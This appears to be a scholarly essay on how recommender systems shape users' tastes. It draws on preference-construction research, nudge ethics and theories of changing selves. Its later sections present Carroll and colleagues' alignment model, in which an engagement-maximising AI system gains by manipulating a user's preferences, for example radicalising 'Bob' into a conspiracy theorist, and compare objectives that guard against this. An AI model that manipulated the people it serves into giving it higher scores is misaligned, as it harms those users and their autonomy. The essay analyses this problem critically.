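### A good result by a hidden route

Suppose Mara has been watching clips until after midnight and sleeping five hours. The service secretly adds a three-second delay before each clip she opens after eleven. The clips start to feel tedious, and within two months she loses her taste for them at that hour. She now sleeps seven hours and has the energy to see her sister at weekends. She tells friends that clips simply got boring, and she is happy with the change.

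This change is an improvement by the content standard, because she is healthier and sees more of someone she loves. But it fails the process standard, because the company deliberately added the delay, hid it from her and aimed it at her impatience. She would not have blamed the clips if she had known about the delay. The company treated her as the well-meaning friends treated the martini lover.

Both verdicts can be correct, because one is about how her life is going and the other is about how the company treated her. They conflict only when someone has to decide what to do with the delay. Removing it without telling her would be a second hidden intervention, and probably a harmful one. The company should tell her what it did and let her choose. If she keeps the delay, it becomes her own tool, much like the screen-time limits people set on their phones.

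Mara might instead switch the delay off in annoyance and go back to sleeping five hours. Someone who cares only about her health would then wish the company had kept quiet. But she is an adult, and the company can still tell her openly that she slept better with the delay on. For a ten-year-old, the balance would be different, and the company would tell a parent instead.

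## Is there a settled taste to be faithful to?

Most ways of judging what happened to Mara assume she had a taste before the recommender influenced it, such as the liking for documentaries she declared in January. If she had no settled taste then, the service can hardly be faulted for departing from it. Psychologists have found that people often form preferences while choosing or answering a question, a process called preference construction.

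### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One pair looked like this:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

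In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot, and said which they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who would rather play the safe bet ought to ask more for it, but 127 of the 173 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

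Hardly anyone made the opposite reversal, though carelessness alone would have produced both kinds about equally often. The students who reversed weren't indifferent either, since they had rated their preferences as being just as strong as the other students had.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the risk, but not by enough, so they overprice the long shot. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting number and give more weight to the chances of winning. One student said that his opinion of the long shot changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

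The effect persisted with careful instructions and real money. Of 14 students who played the bets for money, 11 reversed at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one who had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times in a row, but had asked for 500, 650 and 550 points to sell the long shot and only 400 each time to sell the safe bet. Anyone could exploit those answers by selling him the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would lose 150 points and own neither bet. Six of the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how such trades could exploit them. The other two insisted that their original answers showed how they felt.

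In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino with 44 players who staked their own money. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they put a higher price on the other one 81% of the time. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected strong incentives and strict controls to remove the effect, but it persisted in their 1979 experiment.

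Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe preference reversals as easy to replicate, but they found that most disappeared when they inferred what each bet was worth to people from repeated choices between the bet and various sums of money. These inferred values mostly agreed with people's choices between bets. When the same people stated prices directly, the reversals came back. So people's choices and their stated prices each follow a fairly regular order, but the two orders differ.

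Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) go further in defending stable preferences. In *Preference Reversals*, they reanalysed earlier experiments and concluded that when people are paid in a way that rewards honest answers, stable preferences plus ordinary errors explain the results as well as any model could. Researchers agree that reversals occur, but still disagree about whether they show that people lack stable preferences.

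The finding matters for any service that compares what people say with what they do. Mara answered a question about documentaries on their own when she signed up, but in the service's even pairs she chooses between a documentary and a clip. Her answers could differ even if she had given both on the same day. The service can rule this out by asking the same kind of question each time.

### A price from a social security number

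Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, wine and chocolates. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price, so that 25 became $25, and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth were willing to pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for students in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball.

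To explain how valuations can be coherent yet arbitrary, Ariely and colleagues imagine a shopper who might pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the ordinary bottle, she will then value the rare one at more than $25. An economist could mistake her consistent answers for evidence of settled tastes, but a different first price would have led to different answers.

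Experience didn't remove the effect. In a second experiment, 132 people listened to an unpleasant tone. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50. Over nine rounds, the first group wanted an average of 40 cents to listen again and the second group wanted 60, and the gap did not close.

The first number also had the most lasting influence. In another experiment, people heard three different sounds, and the suggested payment either rose from 10 cents to 50 to 90 or fell from 90 to 50 to 10. By the third sound, people who had started at 10 wanted 45 cents and those who had started at 90 wanted 63, even though the latest suggestion was 90 for the first group and 10 for the second. If tastes behaved like this, a service's first few recommendations might influence a new user more than hundreds of later ones.

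But when Ariely and colleagues asked people to rank the tone among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream, the random number had no detectable effect on the ranking. People seem to have been unsure how to put a price on their dislike but fairly sure how much they disliked the tone compared with other things.

Later research has also found smaller effects. *Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined 53 studies of how a number shown beforehand affects what people will pay or accept, and found a moderate effect overall. A replication by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, found "very weak anchoring effects" for ordinary goods. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports a large average effect across about 2,600 results, but these cover many kinds of judgement, and numbers that people just happened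 to see had little or no effect. The threefold difference in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

Li and colleagues found stronger effects when the number wasn't random. Recommender rankings are closer to this case, since users reasonably take a place at the top of the list as a sign that something is worth watching.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

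Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested liking more directly in a 2005 experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when later suspicions were included. Some justified their choice with details found only in the photograph they were holding, such as earrings.

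Members of the same group later got similar results with jam and tea in a supermarket, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Other laboratories have found choice blindness too, though detection varies a good deal with the task. In a 2014 study, Johansson and Hall's group asked participants to choose again between the same faces, and participants tended to favour the face they had been led to believe they chose the first time.

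Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. She may have had a slight one and forgotten which face she preferred, and few people would miss a swap between a photograph of their sister and one of a stranger. The 2014 result is more troubling for recommender systems. If Mara sees a row of videos labelled "Because you love short animation" and believes the label, it could help make her love short animation.

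### The search for an inner rational agent

Such findings conflict with theories of rational choice, which assume that equivalent ways of asking for a preference will produce the same ranking. Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that when the rankings differ, it is unclear which one is the person's preference, or in what sense she had one before anyone asked. In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the possibilities with three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. A person who constructs her preference when asked is like the third umpire.

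Many economists accept the experiments but still hope to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of ignorance, inattention and bad reasoning. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized this project for picturing a human being as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. Sugden has since written that this picture "lacks psychological foundations", a claim that Fumagalli (2025) quotes and answers in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

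Suppose a cafeteria customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Imagining him with perfect information and flawless logic might not reveal a true preference, because his choice might still depend on the layout. Cake at the front may simply look more tempting to him, and no fact about cake or rule of logic determines how tempted he should feel.

The same could be true of Mara. She might know everything about her sleep, her viewing and the recommender, and still want whichever appears first on the screen, a clip or a documentary. Correcting her mistakes would then leave her with two preferences, one for each order.

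### Practice, steady comparisons and informed preferences

Plott offered one reply in 1996, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He suggested that people's first choices in an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and that practice, feedback and incentives bring their choices into line with preferences they already had. If he is right, we can learn little about experienced consumers from laboratory results.

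The evidence for this is mixed. In *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Kim and Hoffman let people watch the bets being played before they made any decisions. The usual reversals became less common but still outnumbered the opposite kind. The people who heard the unpleasant tone also had plenty of practice, and their prices did not converge.

It is also hard to tell whether someone using a recommender has discovered a taste or acquired one. After six months of clips, Mara chooses them consistently, but we would expect that whether she had discovered an old liking or the service had given her a new one. Comparing users who started on different feeds would help. If their tastes grew more alike as they all gained experience of both kinds of video, that would support discovery. If their tastes stayed as far apart as those of the two groups listening to the tone, that would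 look more like construction.

Another reply is that people can have stable preferences even when their answers are unstable. The business students didn't know what a keyboard was worth to them, but nearly all of them valued it above a trackball. Mara may likewise be unsure whether she wants a clip or a documentary, but quite sure that she wants to laugh and be in bed by midnight. This is plausible, but the experiments show only that people rank similar products consistently, not that they have stable values about health or how to spend a life.

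Fumagalli's defence of preferences as a measure of welfare is the most careful of the replies. He distinguishes the preferences people actually have from the ideal ones they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. He defends a middle position, that people are better off when they satisfy informed preferences, which they can form from accurate information and considered judgement. These preferences must be reasonably consistent but need not be perfect. He argues that anyone can check whether a preference meets these conditions without supposing that an inner agent already held it.

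He illustrates this with a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It counts option A as better for a person than option B only if she never chooses B when A is available. If her choices between them change with circumstances that don't affect her welfare, the method doesn't rank them, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options. Bernheim accepts that people often weigh up their experiences only when they have to choose, so the method is compatible with preference construction. For prices, the method gives a range. The shopper who might pay between $5 and $30 for ordinary wine gains if she gets it for $3 and loses if she pays $60, but the method may not settle whether she gains or loses at $25.

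This answers the objection about an inner agent, but the theory then supports fewer judgements about what is better for someone. Mara picks the documentary from an even pair one time in ten, so strictly neither kind of video is better for her, unless we can show that some of those choices were mistakes. We would also have to decide which circumstances are irrelevant. The position of a video on the screen probably is, but tiredness may be a good reason to prefer something short. Fumagalli accepts that judgements about welfare depend partly on values, and says that this is true of every theory of welfare.

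### What each standard loses

If Mara constructs some of her preferences, her present taste is an ambiguous standard, because the service's layout helps shape them. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two imaginary politicians, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drink-driving. People who judged them separately favoured the first, and people who saw them side by side preferred the second. Similarly, Mara is more likely to judge a video on its own if it starts automatically, and to compare it with others if she chooses from a menu. She could sincerely like a clip when it starts by itself and still prefer the documentary when she sees both.

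An anchor deserves less weight as a description of her taste if the form's wording helped shape her answer. It can still help detect a change in her taste, provided the service measures it the same way each time, because people can be consistent in their comparisons even when the starting point was arbitrary. An instruction such as "no more than two clips on a weeknight" is less affected by the wording, since it was never a report of her taste.

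Random assignment can still show how much two feeds cause people's choices to differ. But the people given the even mix constructed their choices too, so the counterfactual baseline shows what another environment would have produced and can't be treated as Mara's real taste.

The question is hardest for reflective endorsement, because people may also construct the answers they give on reflection. Franklin and colleagues note that how people settle conflicts between their preferences often depends on their circumstances and on how the issue is framed. They also point out that favoring calm, informed thought is itself a preference about preferences, since some people feel that their emotional moments show what they really want. Mara might therefore have judged her taste for clips differently if someone else had asked her or if she had been in another mood.

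This most damages theories that treat an ideal adviser's verdict as a fact to be discovered. It does much less damage to Frankfurt's view that a person makes a desire her own by identifying with it. A promise binds someone although it didn't exist until she made it, and an endorsement might have authority in the same way. But if Mara forms her endorsement when the service asks for it, whoever writes the question has some influence on her answer. Judging a taste by how it affects her health or friendships remains largely possible, since that never required her to have an earlier preference.

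### An excuse for the company?

The company could use this to argue that it changed nothing, because Mara had no settled taste to change, and that any arrangement of the screen would have influenced her. Both points have some merit. Nobody can overwrite a taste that didn't exist, and if every layout influences people, influencing them can't be wrong in itself.

But the excuse covers only the complaint that the service was unfaithful to her. A teacher who plays a child the first music he hears can't have corrupted his taste, yet she is responsible for what she chooses to play. The less settled Mara's tastes were, the more the result depended on the company's choices. If the company also tests layouts on thousands of users and keeps the one that produces the most viewing, it has a better idea than she does of each layout's effects. Its responsibility grows with its share of the influence and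 its ability to foresee the result.

A company that says its users had no settled tastes to distort can't also use its usual defence that it gives people what they want. If users wanted nothing in particular until the service prompted them, satisfying the resulting want is weak evidence that they benefited. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* makes a similar point about markets: if people don't reliably know what they like, we can't assume that a voluntary trade leaves them better off. Its example is the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat.

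None of this makes the taste bad for her, but the company owes her a better reason for its choice than that she came to like the result.

### Firm tastes and loose ones

How much of this applies depends on how settled a particular taste is. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1951 study by Mosteller and Nogee, who repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-in-three chance of losing 5 cents. One person always refused when the possible win was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16. His preference was less firm between those amounts, where he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same gamble, accepting more often as the prize grew.

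Political views seem to vary in the same way. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed changed people's opinions on several current issues but had no detectable effect on which party they identified with. Someone may have supported a party for thirty years but never thought about a particular investigation until they saw a post about it.

These studies didn't compare music with news or religion with films, so they don't justify sorting whole subjects into firm and loose tastes. It is safer to check whether a person's choices stay the same when the options are offered differently. Suppose Mara turns down horror films whether the service offers them singly, beside a clip or for next weekend. That taste is firm, and the service would be disregarding a real preference if it kept pushing horror at her until she gave in. But suppose that, when offered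 a clip and a documentary, she picks the clip nine times in ten if she is choosing for that night, and the documentary half the time if she is choosing on Monday for Friday. Then she has no single ranking of the two that the service could be faithful to.

For unsettled tastes like this one, the service can give her a fair chance to form a preference. It could start new users on a varied mix, show options side by side before it plays anything automatically, and avoid telling people what they love based on a few taps. If she then settles on clips, she will still have constructed that preference, but with documentaries among her options.

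## Whose endorsement counts: the earlier or the later self?

If Mara settles on clips after a fair trial, she will probably be happy with her new taste in July, though the prospect might have dismayed her in January. Both reactions can be sincere and well considered, so anyone who judges the change by her endorsement has to decide which reaction counts, or how to combine them.

### Four possible answers

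Suppose we could ask a person about a new taste twice, before she acquires it and afterwards, each time with the relevant information and without pressure. For Mara, the four combinations might look like this:

| | She approves afterwards | She disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She approved beforehand | She asked for help learning to enjoy short animation and is glad she learned | She asked the service to make her a devotee of serious films and now resents the result |
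| She disapproved beforehand | She would have refused a taste for clips and now loves having it | She would have refused a taste for clips and now wishes she could lose it |

If a user approves of her new taste both before and after she acquires it, a critic of the service usually needs some other ground for complaint. The company can hardly claim that she wants the taste if she disapproves of it both times.

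The dispute is about the two mixed cases, where Mara approves of the change only beforehand or only afterwards. If she approves only afterwards, her approval may be a product of the change it is supposed to justify, and if she approves only beforehand, she may have misjudged what she was asking for. A service that always went by the later self's view could justify almost any taste it managed to instill, while always going by the earlier self's view would risk locking users into their existing tastes.

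### Glad afterwards

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein side with the later self in their work on nudges. A nudge changes how people see their options without removing any of them, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards. A ranked feed is much like a long series of small nudges, so the test is easy to apply to recommenders.

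In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses an objection that Sunstein himself raised with the philosopher L. A. Paul. Suppose the government nudges a man who prefers life without children into adopting a child, and he comes to love the child and is delighted that the government nudged him. The nudge passes the test, even though the government pushed him towards something he didn't want, knowing that this would change what he wanted.

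Pettigrew compares the test to what Elizabeth Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Such reasoning can be sensible when someone on a comfortable sofa is deciding whether to go for a run. In Pettigrew's version of one of Harman's counterexamples, Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will have a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she would avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had it rather than a different one, but this is a bad reason not to wait.

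The gladness is genuine in both examples, but the other choice would probably have led to it too. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that the test is indeterminate for life-changing decisions because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think looking directly at people's welfare may resolve some of these cases, despite serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared. Mara's taste for clips is a smaller matter, but her gladness in July has the same weakness as her satisfaction scores, which might have been just as high for documentaries.

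### What the earlier self couldn't know

A person who disapproves of a change beforehand may not know what she is rejecting. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) concerns experiences that change both what people know and what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which teaches a person what love is like, something she couldn't have learned otherwise, and can also change her core preferences and goals.

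Becoming a parent can have both effects. Paul's view is that people may have no satisfactory reasons for such a choice under common assumptions, including some from standard decision theory (post from Oxford University Press, 2021). In that theory, a person rates each outcome by her own values and chooses the best. But she can't confidently rate parenthood before she knows what it is like, and her values may change once she is a parent.

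Edna Ullmann-Margalit identified the problem before Paul did. Her *Big Decisions* (2006) suggests that decision theory applies only to middle-sized decisions, just as Newtonian physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. *Opting*, a summary from 1984–85, contrasts opting, a big choice that transforms the chooser, with converting and drifting. People drift when they move into a different life through many small steps without ever deciding to.

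Most changes of taste on a recommender are closer to drift than to a deliberate choice. Mara chose one clip after another but never approved or disapproved of the change as a whole, so the service would have had to ask her about it in advance.

Her answer in January would have been fairly well informed about clips, since anyone can try one in a minute. She would have known less about what it is like to have a taste for them, such as how it feels when a long film starts to seem like work. This gap in knowledge is much smaller than a prospective parent's, so the service has much less reason to dismiss her answer. A recommender that drew someone into a new religion would raise a harder question.

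Ignorance doesn't explain every objection people make beforehand. Parfit describes a young Russian with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent and, if he later asks her to, to think of him as a corrupted version of his younger self.

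Suppose he does ask her in middle age. He predicted this when he was young, so he must have had some idea of what he was objecting to. The older man might reply that he was naive at twenty and has since learned what a family costs. Each self can dismiss the other's values as the result of comfort or inexperience, and further reflection may only make each more certain.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes changes in which the earlier and later selves cooperate. An aspirant tries to acquire a value she doesn't yet fully have. For example, she takes a music appreciation class because she suspects there is more in the music than she can hear. She can't yet fully explain why the class is worth taking, because she would first need to appreciate the music, so she acts on a partial understanding that she expects to improve. The later self's approval then completes something the earlier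 self was trying to do.

A recommender could support aspiration by letting Mara say what she would like to learn to enjoy. Her answer would justify showing her slow films that she doesn't like yet. But people can also aspire to something bad. Someone who sets out to discover the hidden truth about an epidemic may study for months, endorse every step, and end up with false beliefs.

### Giving each self a weight

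In *Choosing for changing selves*, Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which every self counts. He worked out the idea after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child, and he describes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. The present self decides on behalf of the others, so it should use a weighted average of all their values.

He puts numbers on the example of the man who prefers not to have children:

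| | Value of life without children | Value of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before he decides | 12 | 8 |
| Afterwards, if he adopts | 4 | 128 |
| Afterwards, if he doesn't | 12 | 8 |

Suppose he gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self. The value of becoming a parent is then:

¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

Remaining childless has a value of 12 whatever the weights, because his values don't change in that life. The weighted average therefore favours adopting, although he currently prefers not to.

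Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate if the person's weighted values favour it both before and after. The same kind of nudge to adopt was a counterexample to Thaler and Sunstein's test, but on these numbers Pettigrew accepts it because the man's own weighting now supports it in advance.

The weights also matter when someone would approve both before and afterwards. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, those values will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood either way, but he would value his life far less after adopting. With the same weights, becoming a parent scores 99 and remaining without children scores 120, so the nudge fails.

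Something similar could happen with a feed. It might make Mara so restless that she enjoyed every kind of evening less but still preferred the feed to anything else. She might have asked for it beforehand and be unwilling to give it up afterwards. She would then be worse off even though she approved both times, so a change that both selves approve of isn't always safe.

Pettigrew thinks a person is obliged to give each of her selves some weight, unless she finds that self's values morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices, or a future self who will bear most of the consequences, may deserve more. She is also allowed to give less weight to a future self she barely recognises, but she doesn't have to.

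This method has a problem when someone else can produce intense feelings in the future self. Suppose that in January Mara values an evening of documentaries at 10 and an evening of clips at 6, and that six months of clips would raise the value of clips to 14. With Pettigrew's weights, the change scores 8, compared with 10 for staying as she is. With equal weights, both score 10. But if the service could make her value clips at 26, the change would score 11 with Pettigrew's weights and win. A future self with any fixed positive weight can outweigh the present one if its feelings are strong enough. Mara could give little weight to a self whose enthusiasm the service had produced, but averaging doesn't require her to do so.

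Many people have never decided how much weight to give their future selves. In those cases, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only if there is strong evidence that the person would choose weights that favour it. He rejects letting the government choose a person's ends when she hasn't set them. He worries about governments shaping their citizens' ends, and suggests that this worry may extend to any actor with very significant power over someone's life. A large platform arguably has such power. Pettigrew acknowledges that the knowledge his test requires is hard to get, even for a government.

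### A person whose scores change

Micah Carroll, who led the work on penalising preference shifts, later studied the conflict between earlier and later selves mathematically. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a standard model of decision-making in which a system takes a series of actions and a reward function scores each one. Engineers look for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

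In the new model, the scores depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes any beliefs, emotions and preferences that affect how she rates what the system does. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so different versions of the person can score the same action differently. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

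In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. The scores for each step are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob as he naturally is would want the system never to show him this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the system always to show it to him, even if he later lost his new beliefs.

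One obvious way to combine their scores is to let Bob score each step as he is at that step and then add up the results. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points because Bob doesn't want it. Each later one earns 100 because by then he does:

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
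| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Beyond two steps, the best policy by this measure is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time implicitly use this kind of total, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

Bob ends up much happier with what he sees, but the total shows that he is better off only if a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. If the earlier Bob knew that the system would add up the scores, he could rate the first conspiracy theory at −10,000 to protect himself. The later Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

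Maximising the total score can lead a system to act against a preference that both selves share. In another example, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but the influenced self scores both options higher. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximised the total would therefore influence the person to produce the self that gives higher scores.

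### When influence pays in the long run

Carroll and colleagues prove a result about totals of this kind (Theorem 1). It applies to a person with two possible reward functions, in a model without chance, where the system can move her from the first to the second but not back. Suppose that after the move some policy earns a higher average score per step, by her new reward function, than any policy could earn by her old one if the system left her unchanged. Then, over a long enough period, every policy that maximises the total will change her.

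A service that changes a user's preferences loses a limited number of points during the change but gains extra points at every later step. Suppose documentaries earn 6 points an evening from Mara as she is. Making her prefer clips takes 30 evenings that earn 1 point each, and after that clips earn 7 points an evening. The service loses 150 points over the first 30 evenings and then gains one extra point an evening, so it breaks even after 180 evenings in total. With a smaller gain per evening, it would still recover the loss, but later.

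The theorem shows that the incentive isn't limited to the numbers in Bob's example. It doesn't show that a real recommender would discover the strategy, or that clips would earn more from real users. Bob's example also doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, since he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing.

Giving the system a shorter time horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a higher immediate response but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system that considers only the next response chooses clickbait. Looking further ahead can prevent this, which Carroll and colleagues report was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

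### Eight ways to choose whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. In the table, "natural" means what would happen if the system did nothing.

| Objective | Whose scores the system uses | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Rewards changing her into someone who gives higher scores |
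| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Can lock in her old preferences or make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would naturally have had | Gives up on improving her natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but her preferences must develop exactly as they naturally would | May leave the system able to do little or nothing |
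| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one cognitive state that someone has judged correct | Someone has to choose that state, and the system may still move her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every cognitive state she could reach, each compared with inaction | Often permits only inaction |

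The objective that looks safest for Bob fails in an example adapted from Parfit's remarks about wanting to be a poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate the life and rate each further step −10.

The best policy under Derek's initial reward function is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant. The best policy under the real-time objective is to leave him alone, since that objective includes his later misery. The results are reversed for Bob, because the best policies under the initial and natural shifts objectives protect him from conspiracy theories, while the best policy under the real-time objective turns him into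 a conspiracy theorist.

Bob approves of the change in his preferences only afterwards, while Derek approves of his only beforehand. A company that chose an objective with only one of them in mind would probably get the other wrong. Switching between the earlier and later self's judgment case by case wouldn't be principled unless the company could explain why one self should be believed in one case and not in the other.

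### Letting every self refuse

The last objective in the table tries to avoid choosing between selves. It uses a test that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability (the "UD" in the name). A policy π passes if every reachable version of the person expects it to be at least as good as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward, using θ's reward function at every step. If several policies pass, the system chooses one that is Pareto-optimal among them, hence the "Pareto" in the name: no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

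The test permits influence that every self welcomes. A tutor who makes a pupil better at mathematics might pass, if the pupil would approve both before and after the lessons. But under Bob's natural reward function, each conspiracy theory he is shown scores −100, where he would otherwise have scored 10. Any policy that includes even one is worse than inaction by that function, so only inaction passes.

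This happens often because one objection is enough, however weak. Suppose the service wants to put one good documentary on Mara's weekend screen. She would have been delighted in January, but by July she might slightly prefer the clip it would replace. If inaction means leaving the screen as it is, her small loss blocks the change, just as a serious harm would.

A possible self can also block a policy, even if that self never exists. A cognitive state is reachable if some policy could produce it, including a policy nobody intends to use. If the service could turn Mara into someone who detested nature films, that possible Mara would be entitled to object to nature films now. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible objectors there are, so the test becomes stricter as the system becomes more powerful.

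Inaction itself is never tested, although it can be the worse path, as it was for the lonely teenager. As with any baseline, someone also has to choose what counts as inaction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction and call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

Even unanimous approval doesn't guarantee a good result. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues describe a man who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, so that he drinks two. This is better than doing nothing by every reward function he could come to have, so the policy has unanimous approval. But he now scores his days at −5 instead of −1, because he is anxious and still misses his target. The researchers call the example implausible and don't say whether the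 result is desirable. It resembles Pettigrew's unhappy parent, who would also approve both before and after, and end up worse off by his own later values.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the test may be too restrictive. If it leaves a system with nothing useful to do, they suggest that people may need to reconsider building it at all. That advice is reasonable for a system that could radicalise its users, but it would be extreme for a video service whose only failing was that one of Mara's possible selves would miss a clip.

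### Looking at the whole course of a change

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on this model and treat preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. They want designers to regulate how a system influences the development of all four, with limits on manipulation, so that the person's values remain coherent, well informed and reflectively endorsed.

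Separating a person's goals from her preferences about how to meet them can reduce the conflict between her earlier and later selves. Suppose that in both January and July Mara wants to laugh, learn something and be in bed by midnight, and has changed her mind only about which videos help her do this. The service could then judge the change by her shared goals, without deciding whether her January or July self has more authority. It might find that clips make her laugh more but also keep her up until one.

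This doesn't help when the conflict reaches the deeper layers. Parfit's Russian changes his ideals, and Bob may change what he counts as good evidence. Requiring a person to endorse the course of her preferences on reflection also brings back the original question, because she may endorse it at one point and reject it at another. Kanwal and Tran are right that the whole course of a change matters, but someone still has to decide which of her views of it prevails when they conflict.

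The model used by Carroll and colleagues is similarly limited because it can't directly represent a preference about moving from one set of preferences to another, such as Mara's wish not to acquire new tastes while she is half asleep. They suggest adding such preferences, which would let a designer record that she welcomed a change but objected to the method. The designer would still have to decide what to do if she withdrew the objection after the method had worked.

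### What the numbers leave out

Another example by Carroll and colleagues is mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100, even for times when she is tired.

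Many people who would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories would be more willing to let the trainer nudge Diana, though others would object that she asked it to leave her alone. But the scores and the effects of each action are identical in the two cases, so any formula that uses only those gives the same answer for both. To treat Bob and Diana differently, a designer has to consider other things, such as whether the new beliefs are true, whether the person can easily go back, or how the change affects her health. Those considerations come from judgements about the content of a preference and how it arose.

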